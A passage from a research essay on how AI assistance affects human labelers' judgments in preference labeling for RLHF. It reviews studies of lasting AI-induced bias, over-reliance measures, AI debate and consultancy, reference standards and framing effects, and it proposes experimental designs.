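| 86 medical students, 2025 | 26% (1%) | 76% (39%) |

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from its mistakes. The error rates they report support the second explanation better. An image with 60% dark cells is as hard to judge as one with 40%, so carelessness should have produced errors on both. But in the first study shown in the table, people who had lost the AI misclassified only 2% of the 60/40 images, about the same as people who had never used it.

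In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues reached a similar interpretation of the medical students' results in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, working from the published averages rather than each student's responses. Assuming the correct rule is to call an image dark when more than half of its cells are dark, the AI behaved as though the threshold were below 40%. A student who adopted that threshold would misclassify the 40/60 images, call the equal ones dark, and classify the rest correctly, so a single changed criterion explains the whole pattern.

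Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also point out that the published significance tests treated each student's answers as independent. This is a flaw, but it probably doesn't overturn the result. Even if a student's five answers to one type of image contained no more information than a single answer, the differences of 25 and 37 points in the last row of the table would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

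A changed threshold resembles what could happen to a labeler who comes to require a plan before calling a reply helpful. It is less clear that the students' threshold was a constructed preference. The task had an explicit rule, so students who abandoned it had, in effect, learned something false. On the equal images, where the rule didn't determine an answer, following the AI's earlier pattern was a reasonable guess. The AI also always erred toward the darker color. Without another AI that erred toward the lighter color, these studies can show that an influence lasted but can't distinguish construction from learning.

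More recent experiments suggest that trust in the AI is part of the explanation. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. People who read about its errors followed fewer of its bad recommendations and acquired less of its bias. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but in a third experiment, people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had never had it. The effect of the warnings makes more sense if participants were treating the AI's answers as evidence than if they had merely formed a habit of pressing the same button. However, the warnings may also have made them look more carefully.

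All of these retests took place in the same session as the assistance. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that retested people after a longer delay. The 375 participants held misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with an AI that tried to correct their misconception, some talked with an AI about a neutral topic, and some read a textbook passage. Immediately afterward, the correction group believed the misconception 37 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral group. Two months later, the difference was 21 points.

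The gap between the two groups narrowed by 16 points, but belief in the corrected group rose by only 6. The other 10 points came from the neutral group, where belief fell without any correction. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the experimenters had selected the misconception that each person held most strongly. More people also dropped out of the neutral group, so the exact split is uncertain. Labels could also drift without any assistance if researchers chose pairs on which people had given extreme answers. Researchers therefore need to retest the never-assisted group at every delay instead of treating its first label as a fixed baseline.

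People who read the textbook passage rebounded by 4.5 points, much like those who talked to the corrective AI. We would expect accurate information to cause lasting change whatever its source, so lasting change alone is not a sign of preference construction.

### Less effort or a different preference?

Losing an assistant may also change how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people access to GPT-5 for a series of problems, removed it without warning, and then gave them three more problems. A control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

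| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after AI (never had AI) | Skipped after AI (never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% (74%) | 20% (11%) |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% (77%) | 10% (7%) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% (89%) | 8% (1%) |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, a test that people with the AI could pass without knowing any fractions. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Researchers who retest labels should likewise base exclusions only on what people did before they had assistance.

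The decline in the second experiment was greatest among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the later problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The groups had performed similarly on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may reflect other differences between the groups.

Other evidence is less clear. In a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practiced mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored about 5 points lower (out of 100) on a later exam without it. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the data with methods suited to its 44 classrooms, the 95% confidence interval ran from 12 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the loss of effort in their experiments would have lasted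 until the next day.

Labelers who put in less effort after losing an assistant may appear to have changed their preferences. Suppose careful readers of the job replies split 50–50, but 70% of people who skim choose the blunt reply because its list of three steps stands out. If losing the assistant raises the share who skim from 20% to 40%, the blunt reply's share rises from 54% to 58%. If the assistant had favored the blunt reply, this 4-point rise would look like its lasting influence on labelers.

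Comparing groups whose assistants favored opposite sides removes much of this problem. If losing either assistant makes people skim, both groups move 4 points toward the blunt reply and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison fails if tired labelers save effort by repeating whatever their assistant recommended, but they can't do that on new pairs.

Reduced effort also adds noise, which can defeat the correction for random error. In the earlier example, 26% of assisted labelers gave a different answer at the retest, and the formula attributed this to 12.5% of them having changed their preference. But the same 26% would result if nobody had changed and the error rate had risen from 10% before assistance to 20% after it:

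0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26

A second retest soon after the first can distinguish a new preference from carelessness. If some labelers have settled on a new preference and still make errors 10% of the time, their two later labels will disagree 18% of the time, the same rate as for never-assisted labelers. If they have only become careless, the two later labels will disagree 32% of the time. Researchers should also record how long people take and how many pairs they skip. If labelers who have lost an assistant skip more of the difficult pairs, they will be labeling an easier set than the never-assisted group, and the two groups' percentages will no longer be comparable.

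## What can tasks with known answers show about tasks without them?

A retest can show that a labeler kept the assistant's view, but not whether adopting it was a good idea. Nobody can say for the two job replies, because neither is the correct answer. On factual questions, researchers can score labelers against a known answer and look separately at the questions the assistant got wrong. They can therefore have the same labelers work with the same assistant on both factual and preference items, and use what the labelers do on the factual items to interpret what they do on the preference items.

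### Scoring labelers when the assistant is wrong

Suppose labelers judge whether statements in chatbot replies are true or false, and the assistant judges 80 of every 100 statements correctly. The table compares people working alone with two kinds of assisted labeler. The first adopts the assistant's answer half the time, whether or not it is correct, and the second adopts it only when it is correct.

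| Labelers | Accuracy where assistant is right | Accuracy where assistant is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Follow the assistant half the time | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| Follow it only when it is right | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Overall accuracy improves in both assisted groups, so an improvement doesn't show that labelers are using the assistant's information. The middle columns do distinguish the groups. Let R₀ and R₁ be accuracy without and with assistance on items where the assistant is right, and let W₀ and W₁ be the same for items where it is wrong. Two rates describe what the assistance did:

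Errors corrected = (R₁ − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

Correct answers lost = (W₀ − W₁) / W₀

The second is the over-reliance rate, the share of answers that labelers would have gotten right alone but changed to the assistant's wrong answer. The under-reliance rate is 1 minus the first rate, the share of errors that remain even though the assistant had the right answer. A labeler who adopts the assistant's answer with probability d, whether or not it is right, corrects a share d of their errors and loses a share d of their correct answers. In the table, the first assisted group corrects 50% of its errors and loses 50% of its correct answers, while the second corrects 50% and loses none.

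Many studies define over-reliance more simply, as accepting incorrect advice, and so does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures. By that definition, the first assisted group over-relies on 70% of the assistant's mistakes, but people working alone would give the same wrong answer on 40% of them without seeing the assistant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three classification schemes that differ on this case, in which someone is wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. It counts as over-reliance in one scheme and "detrimental reliance" in another, and the third leaves it out.

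The third scheme, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), collects each person's answer before and after the advice. It includes only cases where the first answer differed from the assistant's, since agreement with good advice may be a coincidence. Its two measures are the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. These measures track individuals, whereas the rates above are net figures for a group and need only one label per person.

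Following right and wrong advice equally often can be reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often someone follows an assistant and how well they can tell its good advice from its bad. The labelers in the table are right 68% of the time alone and the assistant is right 80% of the time, so labelers who couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong would do best to follow all of them. "Deference" here means only that the labeler's response doesn't depend on whether the assistant is right. A labeler who is convinced by a wrong argument produces the same figures as one who never reads it.

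### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed application of this split to labeling is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate, and trained fact-checkers provided the reference labels. An AI fact-checker matched those labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual labelers without assistance.

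The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence in its verdict was 62% or lower, getting only 60.5% of them right. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences because a developer could accept the AI's confident verdicts and leave the rest to people. They compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI's help, and the others saw different parts of its output: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its stated confidence. One group saw a "debate", with an AI-written case for each verdict.

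| What labelers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is the value implied by the others in its row. The paper gives two values for the baseline, 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% in the appendix, and only the lower one fits the split by correctness.

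Evidence alone corrected 28% of the errors labelers would have made where the AI was right, and didn't reduce their accuracy where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict corrected 51% of those errors, but labelers lost about 27% of the correct answers they would have given where the AI was wrong. If they had been following the AI blindly, the two rates would have been equal. But the AI was wrong on two sentences in five, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. If it had been right on 90% of the sentences, the same rates would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 12 points, and a researcher who looked only at the total would have judged the assistant successful.

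People can also avoid over-relying on a form of assistance by ignoring it. Search results alone and the debate neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have disregarded both formats, and the debate was twice as long as any other.

Jain and colleagues also offered some labelers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. People working alone then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%), but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. This is some evidence against compliance, because a labeler who privately thought the AI was wrong had a financial reason to say so.

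The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Showing evidence produced the only significant improvement in overall accuracy among nine comparisons with the baseline, but its p-value of .023 is above the threshold of about .006 that a strict correction for nine comparisons would require. The over-reliance on verdicts shown with reasoning had p-values below .001. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of labelers, who had more practice by then, people working alone were 74.1% accurate on the low-confidence sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

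Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong on a sentence when its final verdict was wrong, but they point out that it could still have found accurate, useful quotations. Labelers may have resisted its mistakes because those quotations supported the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how labelers would respond to accurate quotations that an assistant had selected to favor one side, which is the more worrying case for preference labels.

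Records of what people look at, such as whether a labeler opens the sources, could help because researchers can collect them on preference items as well as factual ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted an AI system less made more use of its underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest (−0.29), and the researchers did not vary trust at random.

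### Why missed errors are not always over-reliance

Without a group that works alone, the same split is harder to interpret. *Bias in the Loop* had 2,784 labelers but no unassisted group. They checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, so that they could control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, of which four had wrong suggestions and three had right ones. It used two rates:

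Undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

Labelers caught 82% of errors that involved a mistyped or invented number, but only 31% of errors where catching the mistake required understanding the rules for which figures counted. A labeler who didn't understand the rules would probably have chosen the wrong figure without the assistant too. A high undercorrection rate can therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as well as trust in the assistant.

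The experiment varied three things at random. Half the labelers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half saw only wrong suggestions in the first three tables, while the others saw only right ones. Half could earn a bonus by finishing in the top 10%. The bonus and the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to later accuracy. Labelers could learn from the early mistakes only if they noticed them. Having to supply corrections made labelers reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so accuracy hardly changed.

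That last result matters for preference labels. If a labeler can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification for choosing the other reply, some of the assistant's apparent influence will come from the extra effort of disagreeing. This effect shows up as more missed errors on factual items, but on the job replies it would look just like persuasion.

Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than any of the three experimental factors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the labelers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favorably missed more errors, while skeptics rejected more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and were more accurate overall. But rejecting suggestions helped because four of the seven were wrong. If skeptics rejected 10 percentage points more of both correct and incorrect suggestions, their accuracy would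 rise by about 1.4 points in this experiment but fall by 8 points with an assistant that was right 90% of the time. The attitudes may therefore reflect how readily people accept suggestions, not how well they judge them. Their link to performance is also only a correlation, since the researchers measured attitudes and could not assign them.

### Right and wrong advice on the same questions

Another weakness of comparing items an assistant gets right with items it gets wrong is that the ones it gets wrong tend to be harder. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted accuracy was 71.3% on items the assistant got right and 61.5% on items it got wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the side the assistant is told to argue.

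Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific papers had supported or contradicted. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with skeptical ones. In each session, a person judged a claim true or false, took part in three rounds of conversation, and judged the claim again. In 448 "consultancy" sessions, GPT-4o argued for a randomly assigned answer. In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated each other.

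| Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate between both sides | 63% | 70% |

The consultancy sessions had large effects in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants arguing for the right answer raised accuracy by 22 points, which is equivalent to correcting 58% of errors. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer lowered it by about 24 points, which is equivalent to losing 39% of correct answers.

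The before-and-after judgments give a more direct measure. People switched answers in 74.7% of sessions when a right consultant opposed their first answer, compared with 50.7% when a wrong consultant did. Part of this 24-point gap may arise because people who start out wrong are less sure of their answer, and so easier to move regardless of the arguments. The sessions in which the consultant *supported* the first answer suggest this, because people still abandoned 19% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones.

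When a wrong consultant opposed a correct first answer, people whose prior beliefs were mainstream gave it up in 60.5% of sessions, compared with 39.1% for skeptics. Evidently, someone whose general view matches the scientific consensus can still be easy to talk out of a correct judgment on a specific claim. Similarly, a labeler's general preference for blunt advice might be a poor guide to how firmly they hold a judgment on one pair of replies.

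The two debaters argued for opposite answers, so labelers could not raise their accuracy just by agreeing with the AI. The 7-point improvement is therefore good evidence that they used the content of the arguments. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that their debate format didn't help at all, but their labelers read two long outputs and couldn't ask questions. Presenting both sides would also be sensible for the job replies, although there would be no accuracy score to show whether people had used what they read.

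### When the reference standard decides the result

All of these measures depend on knowing when the assistant is right. Baltay and colleagues show how much the results can change when the correct answer is in doubt. They scored the students' knee X-ray judgments from the crossover described earlier against two sets of labels, one from the public repository that supplied the images and one from a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel called 23 of the 50 images indeterminate.

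| Reference standard | Without AI | With AI | Result in the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | Significant (p = .002) |
| Panel's labels, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% | Not significant (p = .178) |

Two secondary tests found a small benefit under the panel's labels, so the second row isn't proof that the classifier was useless. But the large benefit in the first row came mainly from the 23 images the panel could not classify. By the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's answer improved accuracy by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the other 27.

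The classifier was trained on other images with labels from the same repository. On images where the experts saw no clear answer, it tended to move students toward the repository's answer, and the scoring counted this as an improvement. The same circularity inflated the F1 scores of models whose suggestions labelers had already seen. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all diseased, the benefit was not significant either way.

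Measured over-reliance also fell. Students agreed with a wrong classifier in 15.6% of judgments under the repository's labels and 7.8% under the panel's. Dropping the indeterminate images accounted for a little over half of the fall, and relabeling the remaining images accounted for the rest. The panel's labels are also open to dispute. Before discussion, its members' ratings on the five-point scale had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

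Researchers should use only items whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste to distinguish labelers who used information from those who deferred, and should report results separately for items on which qualified people disagree. If the reference standard were instead a majority vote of experts on which job reply is better, labelers who moved toward the majority would be counted as using information and those who moved away as deferring. An assistant that had learned from similar experts would then appear helpful on exactly the pairs where "correct" meant only "conventional".

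### What has to carry over to preference items

None of these four studies also gave its labelers preference items, so applying their results to the job replies requires an assumption. The simplest is that people follow the assistant as often when there is no correct answer as when the assistant is wrong about a fact.

Suppose a share u of labelers would choose the blunt reply without the assistant, and every labeler adopts the assistant's choice with probability d. The share choosing the blunt reply will be u + d(1 − u) if the assistant favors it and u(1 − d) if the assistant favors the warm reply. These shares differ by d, so the steering on preference items should equal the over-reliance rate on factual ones. If labelers lose 20% of their correct answers to a wrong assistant, deference alone should produce 20 points of steering. Steering of 30 points would leave 10 points to be explained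 by something else, such as construction through arguments that work only on matters of taste.

The assumption behind that subtraction holds only if labelers are about as unsure of their own view on both kinds of item, find the assistant's arguments about as convincing, and trust it as much on tone as on employment law. Even then, the 20 points could reflect constructed preferences or compliance. A labeler who follows a wrong assistant on a factual item may likewise believe it or only be going along with it, so comparing the job replies with factual items doesn't separate the two explanations.

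There are several reasons to expect more deference when no answer is correct. A labeler can resist a false claim by noticing what is wrong with it, but there may be nothing wrong with either case for a job reply. Someone torn between two options may also be glad of any recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Participants first read advice for or against it:

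| Adviser | Advice | Called pushing right when advised for it | Called pushing right when advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | With an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | Without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The steering from ChatGPT was 43 points with an argument and 54 without one, which was not a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people took the advice as an easy way out of the dilemma. Their analysis included only the 1,269 people who afterward correctly identified both the adviser and its advice. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably less influenced by it, so the steering among all participants may have been smaller. The result differs from that of the study of moral dilemmas described earlier, in which an AI's answers had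 little influence without reasons.

These figures resemble the 47-point gap in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy was 84% with right consultants and 37% with wrong ones. The resemblance doesn't support the assumption, because the people, models and kinds of advice were all different. A comparison requires the same labelers and assistant on items with and without known answers.

Assistance may also make labelers unwilling to say they have no view. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment on factual questions, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy partly restored it. This correction isn't available for preference items, which can't be scored for accuracy. An assistant could turn many non-attitudes into confident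 labels, particularly if the interface has no option for a tie.

On the other hand, people have some authority over their own tastes that they lack over employment law. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as part of the data on which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier findings that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and evidence that AI advice influences moral judgments. People may also choose advisers differently for such tasks. In the four studies of *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, participants chose music with the help of recommendations, and those with more discriminating tastes looked for a similar adviser instead of following the majority. A labeler with strong views on tone may have little use for an assistant that doesn't share them, even if it checks facts well.

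Because there are reasons on both sides, the factual results are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If labelers give up many correct answers when the assistant is wrong, researchers have good reason to doubt the preference labels those labelers produce with its help. If they give up few, they may have caught the assistant's factual mistakes, an ability that would not protect them on preference tasks, where there are no such mistakes to catch.

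### Testing the assumption with intermediate items

Researchers can check part of the assumption by testing whether the same people are susceptible on both factual and preference items. Each labeler would judge many factual items, some with wrong advice, and many preference pairs in which the assistant supports a randomly chosen option. If people whose accuracy drops more with wrong advice are also easier to steer on preferences, a common tendency probably contributes to both. Noise will make the observed correlation smaller than the true one, roughly by a factor of the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4.

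A correlation between people doesn't show that the *average* level of deference is the same, however. Everyone could be twice as easy to steer on matters of taste and the correlation would be unchanged. Testing the level requires items that lie between settled facts and pure preferences:

| Type of item | Example based on the job replies | What could serve as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Do people who resign lose unemployment benefits in this case? | The official rule |
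| Expert judgment | Are six months of savings enough for this person? | The views of independent financial advisers, including how far they disagree |
| Prediction about oneself | Which reply would I find more useful a month from now? | What the labeler reports a month later |
| Preference | Which reply is better? | None |

Researchers should randomize which side the assistant takes at every level. Suppose steering is 20 points on settled facts, 25 on expert judgments and 30 on predictions. Steering of about 35 points on preferences would fit a gradual increase in deference as answers become less definite, while 60 points would suggest that something different happens when there is no answer.

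Researchers have to hold difficulty constant across the levels, or this comparison won't separate the effect of labelers being unsure from the effect of items having no correct answer. The simplest solution is to use only items on which unassisted labelers split about evenly. A question about a little-known benefits rule and the choice between the two replies could both divide labelers 50–50, but only the question about the rule has a right answer. An even split can also occur when each half is certain of its answer, so researchers should also ask labelers how confident they are.

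Baltay and colleagues' indeterminate X-rays are the closest existing example of intermediate items. After seeing the classifier's answer, students changed 142 of 1,173 diagnoses (12%) on those images and 101 of 1,377 (7%) on the clear ones. We would expect this if people defer more when the answer is less definite. But the students may have disagreed with the classifier more often on the indeterminate images, which would have given them more diagnoses to change. A better measure would be how often they switched when their first diagnosis differed from the classifier's.

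Predicting one's own enjoyment is an unusual task because it concerns taste but still has an answer. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* investigates whether people can make this prediction more accurately by consulting others, and IESE, the business school of one of its authors, describes a laboratory study of this kind with 108 participants. In a labeling version, an assistant would predict which reply the labeler will later find more useful. However, the prediction could also affect the labeler's later report, as false predictions did in the recommender experiments. If labelers report finding the blunt reply more useful mainly when the assistant had predicted that they would, the later report cannot serve as an independent answer.

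Mixing the levels in one session can change how people treat the assistant. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people who received no feedback judged advisers largely by how often the advice agreed with their own confident judgments. Labelers who get no feedback may therefore trust the assistant because it shares their taste, while those who learn that it was right about benefits may trust it more on tone. Researchers can measure this effect of factual accuracy by randomly assigning labelers an assistant that is either usually right or often wrong on the factual items, while keeping its comments on the job replies the same. If labelers with the less accurate assistant also follow it less on the job replies, they are judging its taste by its record on facts.

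## Can the framing change while the information stays the same?

Using factual items to interpret preference items requires an assumption about how similarly people treat the two. A framing experiment doesn't need that assumption, because it tests the preference items themselves. Researchers randomly assign labelers to one of two presentations of the same facts about the same pair of replies. If the groups' labels differ by more than chance, new facts can't be the cause, because both groups received the same ones. The experiment also closely matches the definition of construction. The difficulty is keeping the information the same.

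The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. Participants imagined a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nothing was done. Some chose between a program under which "200 people will be saved" and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Others chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths, so the first became "400 people will die". Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* explains that people tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Only 22% of the 155 people who read about deaths chose the certain outcome, according to FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page on the study.

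Even these descriptions may not be fully equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, note that the framing effect disappeared when another researcher stated that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. They also gave each participant both versions of a similar problem. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths.

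### Five ways to reframe the job replies

Suppose an assistant comments on two facts. The blunt reply has a three-step plan but asks no questions, and the warm reply asks two questions but has no plan. Researchers could present these facts differently in several ways:

| What varies | One version | Other version | Is the information the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The blunt reply includes a plan that the warm reply omits" | "The warm reply omits a plan that the blunt reply includes" | The facts are, but the wording may hint at an opinion |
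| Order | The plan first, then the questions | The questions first, then the plan | The facts are, but the order may hint at what matters |
| Emphasis | The plan in bold | The questions in bold | The facts are, but bold type is a stronger hint |
| Stated confidence | "60% confident that the blunt reply is better" | "95% confident that the blunt reply is better" | Usually not |
| Named source | "Comment by a career adviser" | "Comment by a chatbot" | Usually not |

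Both versions in the first row favor the blunt reply, so they test whether criticizing one reply works better than praising the other. Researchers can make the versions favor opposite sides by varying the order or emphasis, or by describing one proportion in two ways. For example, one version could say that six of ten career advisers would give the blunt reply's advice, and the other that four of ten would not.

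The groups would receive different facts if one comment mentioned only the plan and the other only the questions, though that design would be easier. A careful labeler could find the missing fact in the replies, but a hurried one might not. Giving evidence without a verdict has the same weakness if the assistant selects the evidence to favor one side.

Stated confidence gives labelers information if the assistant tends to be right more often when it is more confident. Naming the source of a suggestion does too if, for example, career advisers know more than chatbots about resigning. Telling labelers that their suggested tags came from AI made little difference in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but it might matter more for a comment on employment law. Varying confidence or source is a good way to study trust, but any effect could be a sensible response to evidence.

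### What the choice of words gives away

The first three rows of the table face a less obvious problem. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two frames are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as "half full" and "half empty" do. They are information equivalent only if nobody can draw a relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about the cup's history from the phrase.

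McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave a research team a larger budget when told it had 30 successes in 50 projects than when told it had 20 failures in 50. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe such a team's record to a manager, those who had read that the team was impressive were more likely to mention successes. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason, beyond the numbers, to think well of the team.

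This inference could account for a large framing effect. Suppose labelers believe that an assistant that prefers the blunt reply would mention the plan first 70% of the time, and one that prefers the warm reply would do so 40% of the time. A labeler who initially considers either preference equally likely should update as follows:

P(assistant prefers blunt, if the plan comes first) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) = 64%

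P(assistant prefers blunt, if the questions come first) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 33%

If the labeler trusts the assistant's judgment, that 31-point gap is a reason to label the pair differently, even though the two comments state the same facts.

People seem to draw such inferences from small differences in wording. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states that the groups are equal but treats boys as the standard. In the first of two experiments, 597 people read a report with such sentences in one order or the other, then said which group was naturally more skilled. They also answered eight questions about how a fictional journalist's beliefs and choice of words were related. People who chose the group that the report had treated as the standard got 80% of these questions right, while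 those who chose the other group got 70%. An assistant's comment that "the warm reply is just as clear as the blunt one" could likewise suggest that the blunt reply is clearer.

People don't always accept what they infer. In the same experiment, 71% of participants named one of these sentences as the part of the report that had most influenced them. The order of the groups shifted these participants' answers by 22 percentage points, compared with 42 points for the other participants. Holmes and colleagues didn't find this smaller shift in a second experiment about groups without a stereotype, which suggests that people in the first experiment had resisted a message they disliked.

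Researchers can measure this leakage before a labeling study begins by showing each version of the comment to people who take no other part in the study and asking which reply its writer seems to prefer. If these people give similar answers for both versions, leakage is probably small. Asking the labelers is less reliable, because someone who has just chosen the blunt reply may assume the writer agrees with them.

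### Telling labelers about a coin flip

Because the frame is assigned at random, it carries no information about the assistant's opinion, but labelers don't know that. Researchers can fix this by telling them that a coin flip decided which point came first. Both probabilities in the calculation above then become 50%, so the order gives a labeler no reason to favor either reply.

People may not fully adjust for a frame when they learn that the speaker had little choice in it. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. Reducing a speaker's apparent freedom to choose the frame weakened the framing effect only occasionally, mainly when the same people saw both frames. Making the speaker and listener competitors weakened it consistently. People therefore seem to adjust more readily when they distrust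 a speaker's motives than when they learn that the speaker had little choice. If a framing effect persists after labelers are told that a coin flip set the order, it could reflect construction, or labelers could still be reading meaning into the order out of habit.

Researchers can estimate the role of leakage by also randomizing who is told about the coin flip. Suppose the order of the comment shifts choices by 20 points among labelers who aren't told and by 12 among those who are. The 8-point reduction suggests that leakage explains at least part of the original effect. But detecting the reduction takes far more people than detecting the original effect. With one label per person, researchers need about 95 labelers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 40% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting the difference between shifts of 20 and 12 points, they need about 1,200 in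 each of four groups.

Showing labelers that the order is arbitrary might convince them more than telling them. On a practice pair, they could press a button to shuffle the comment several times. This demonstration would still apply only to what is randomized. If the assistant chose which two facts to mention, labelers could reasonably infer that it considered those facts important.

### Checking that both groups know the same facts

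Two groups shown the same facts may not take in the same ones. Someone who reads about the questions first may stop before reaching the plan. After collecting the labels, researchers should therefore give both groups the same short quiz, with questions such as which reply contains a plan and which asks what the person would miss.

A nonsignificant difference in quiz scores is weak evidence that the groups know the same things. With 200 labelers in each group and about 90% answering correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points either way. Researchers can estimate how much of the framing effect a gap in knowledge would explain. If the share of labelers who know about the plan is 10 points higher in one group, and knowing about it makes people 30 points more likely to choose the blunt reply, the gap explains 3 points.

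Any exclusions should depend on a test that labelers take before researchers assign the frame, not on this quiz.

### Rewording the question

Researchers can also leave out the assistance and change what they ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of shifting labelers toward a chosen rule. Labelers compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Most moves lost one point, hitting a sheep lost 50, and reaching the destination earned 50.

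The experiments targeted two rules. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects during the clip. Regret also takes into account where the vehicle ends up:

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from the end)

For example, suppose the best possible total from the starting position is 45. In one clip, the vehicle loses 3 points but can still earn another 48, so the regret is 0. In another, it picks up a coin and loses only 2 points, but can then earn at most 44, so the regret is 3. The second clip is better by partial return, but the first is better by regret.

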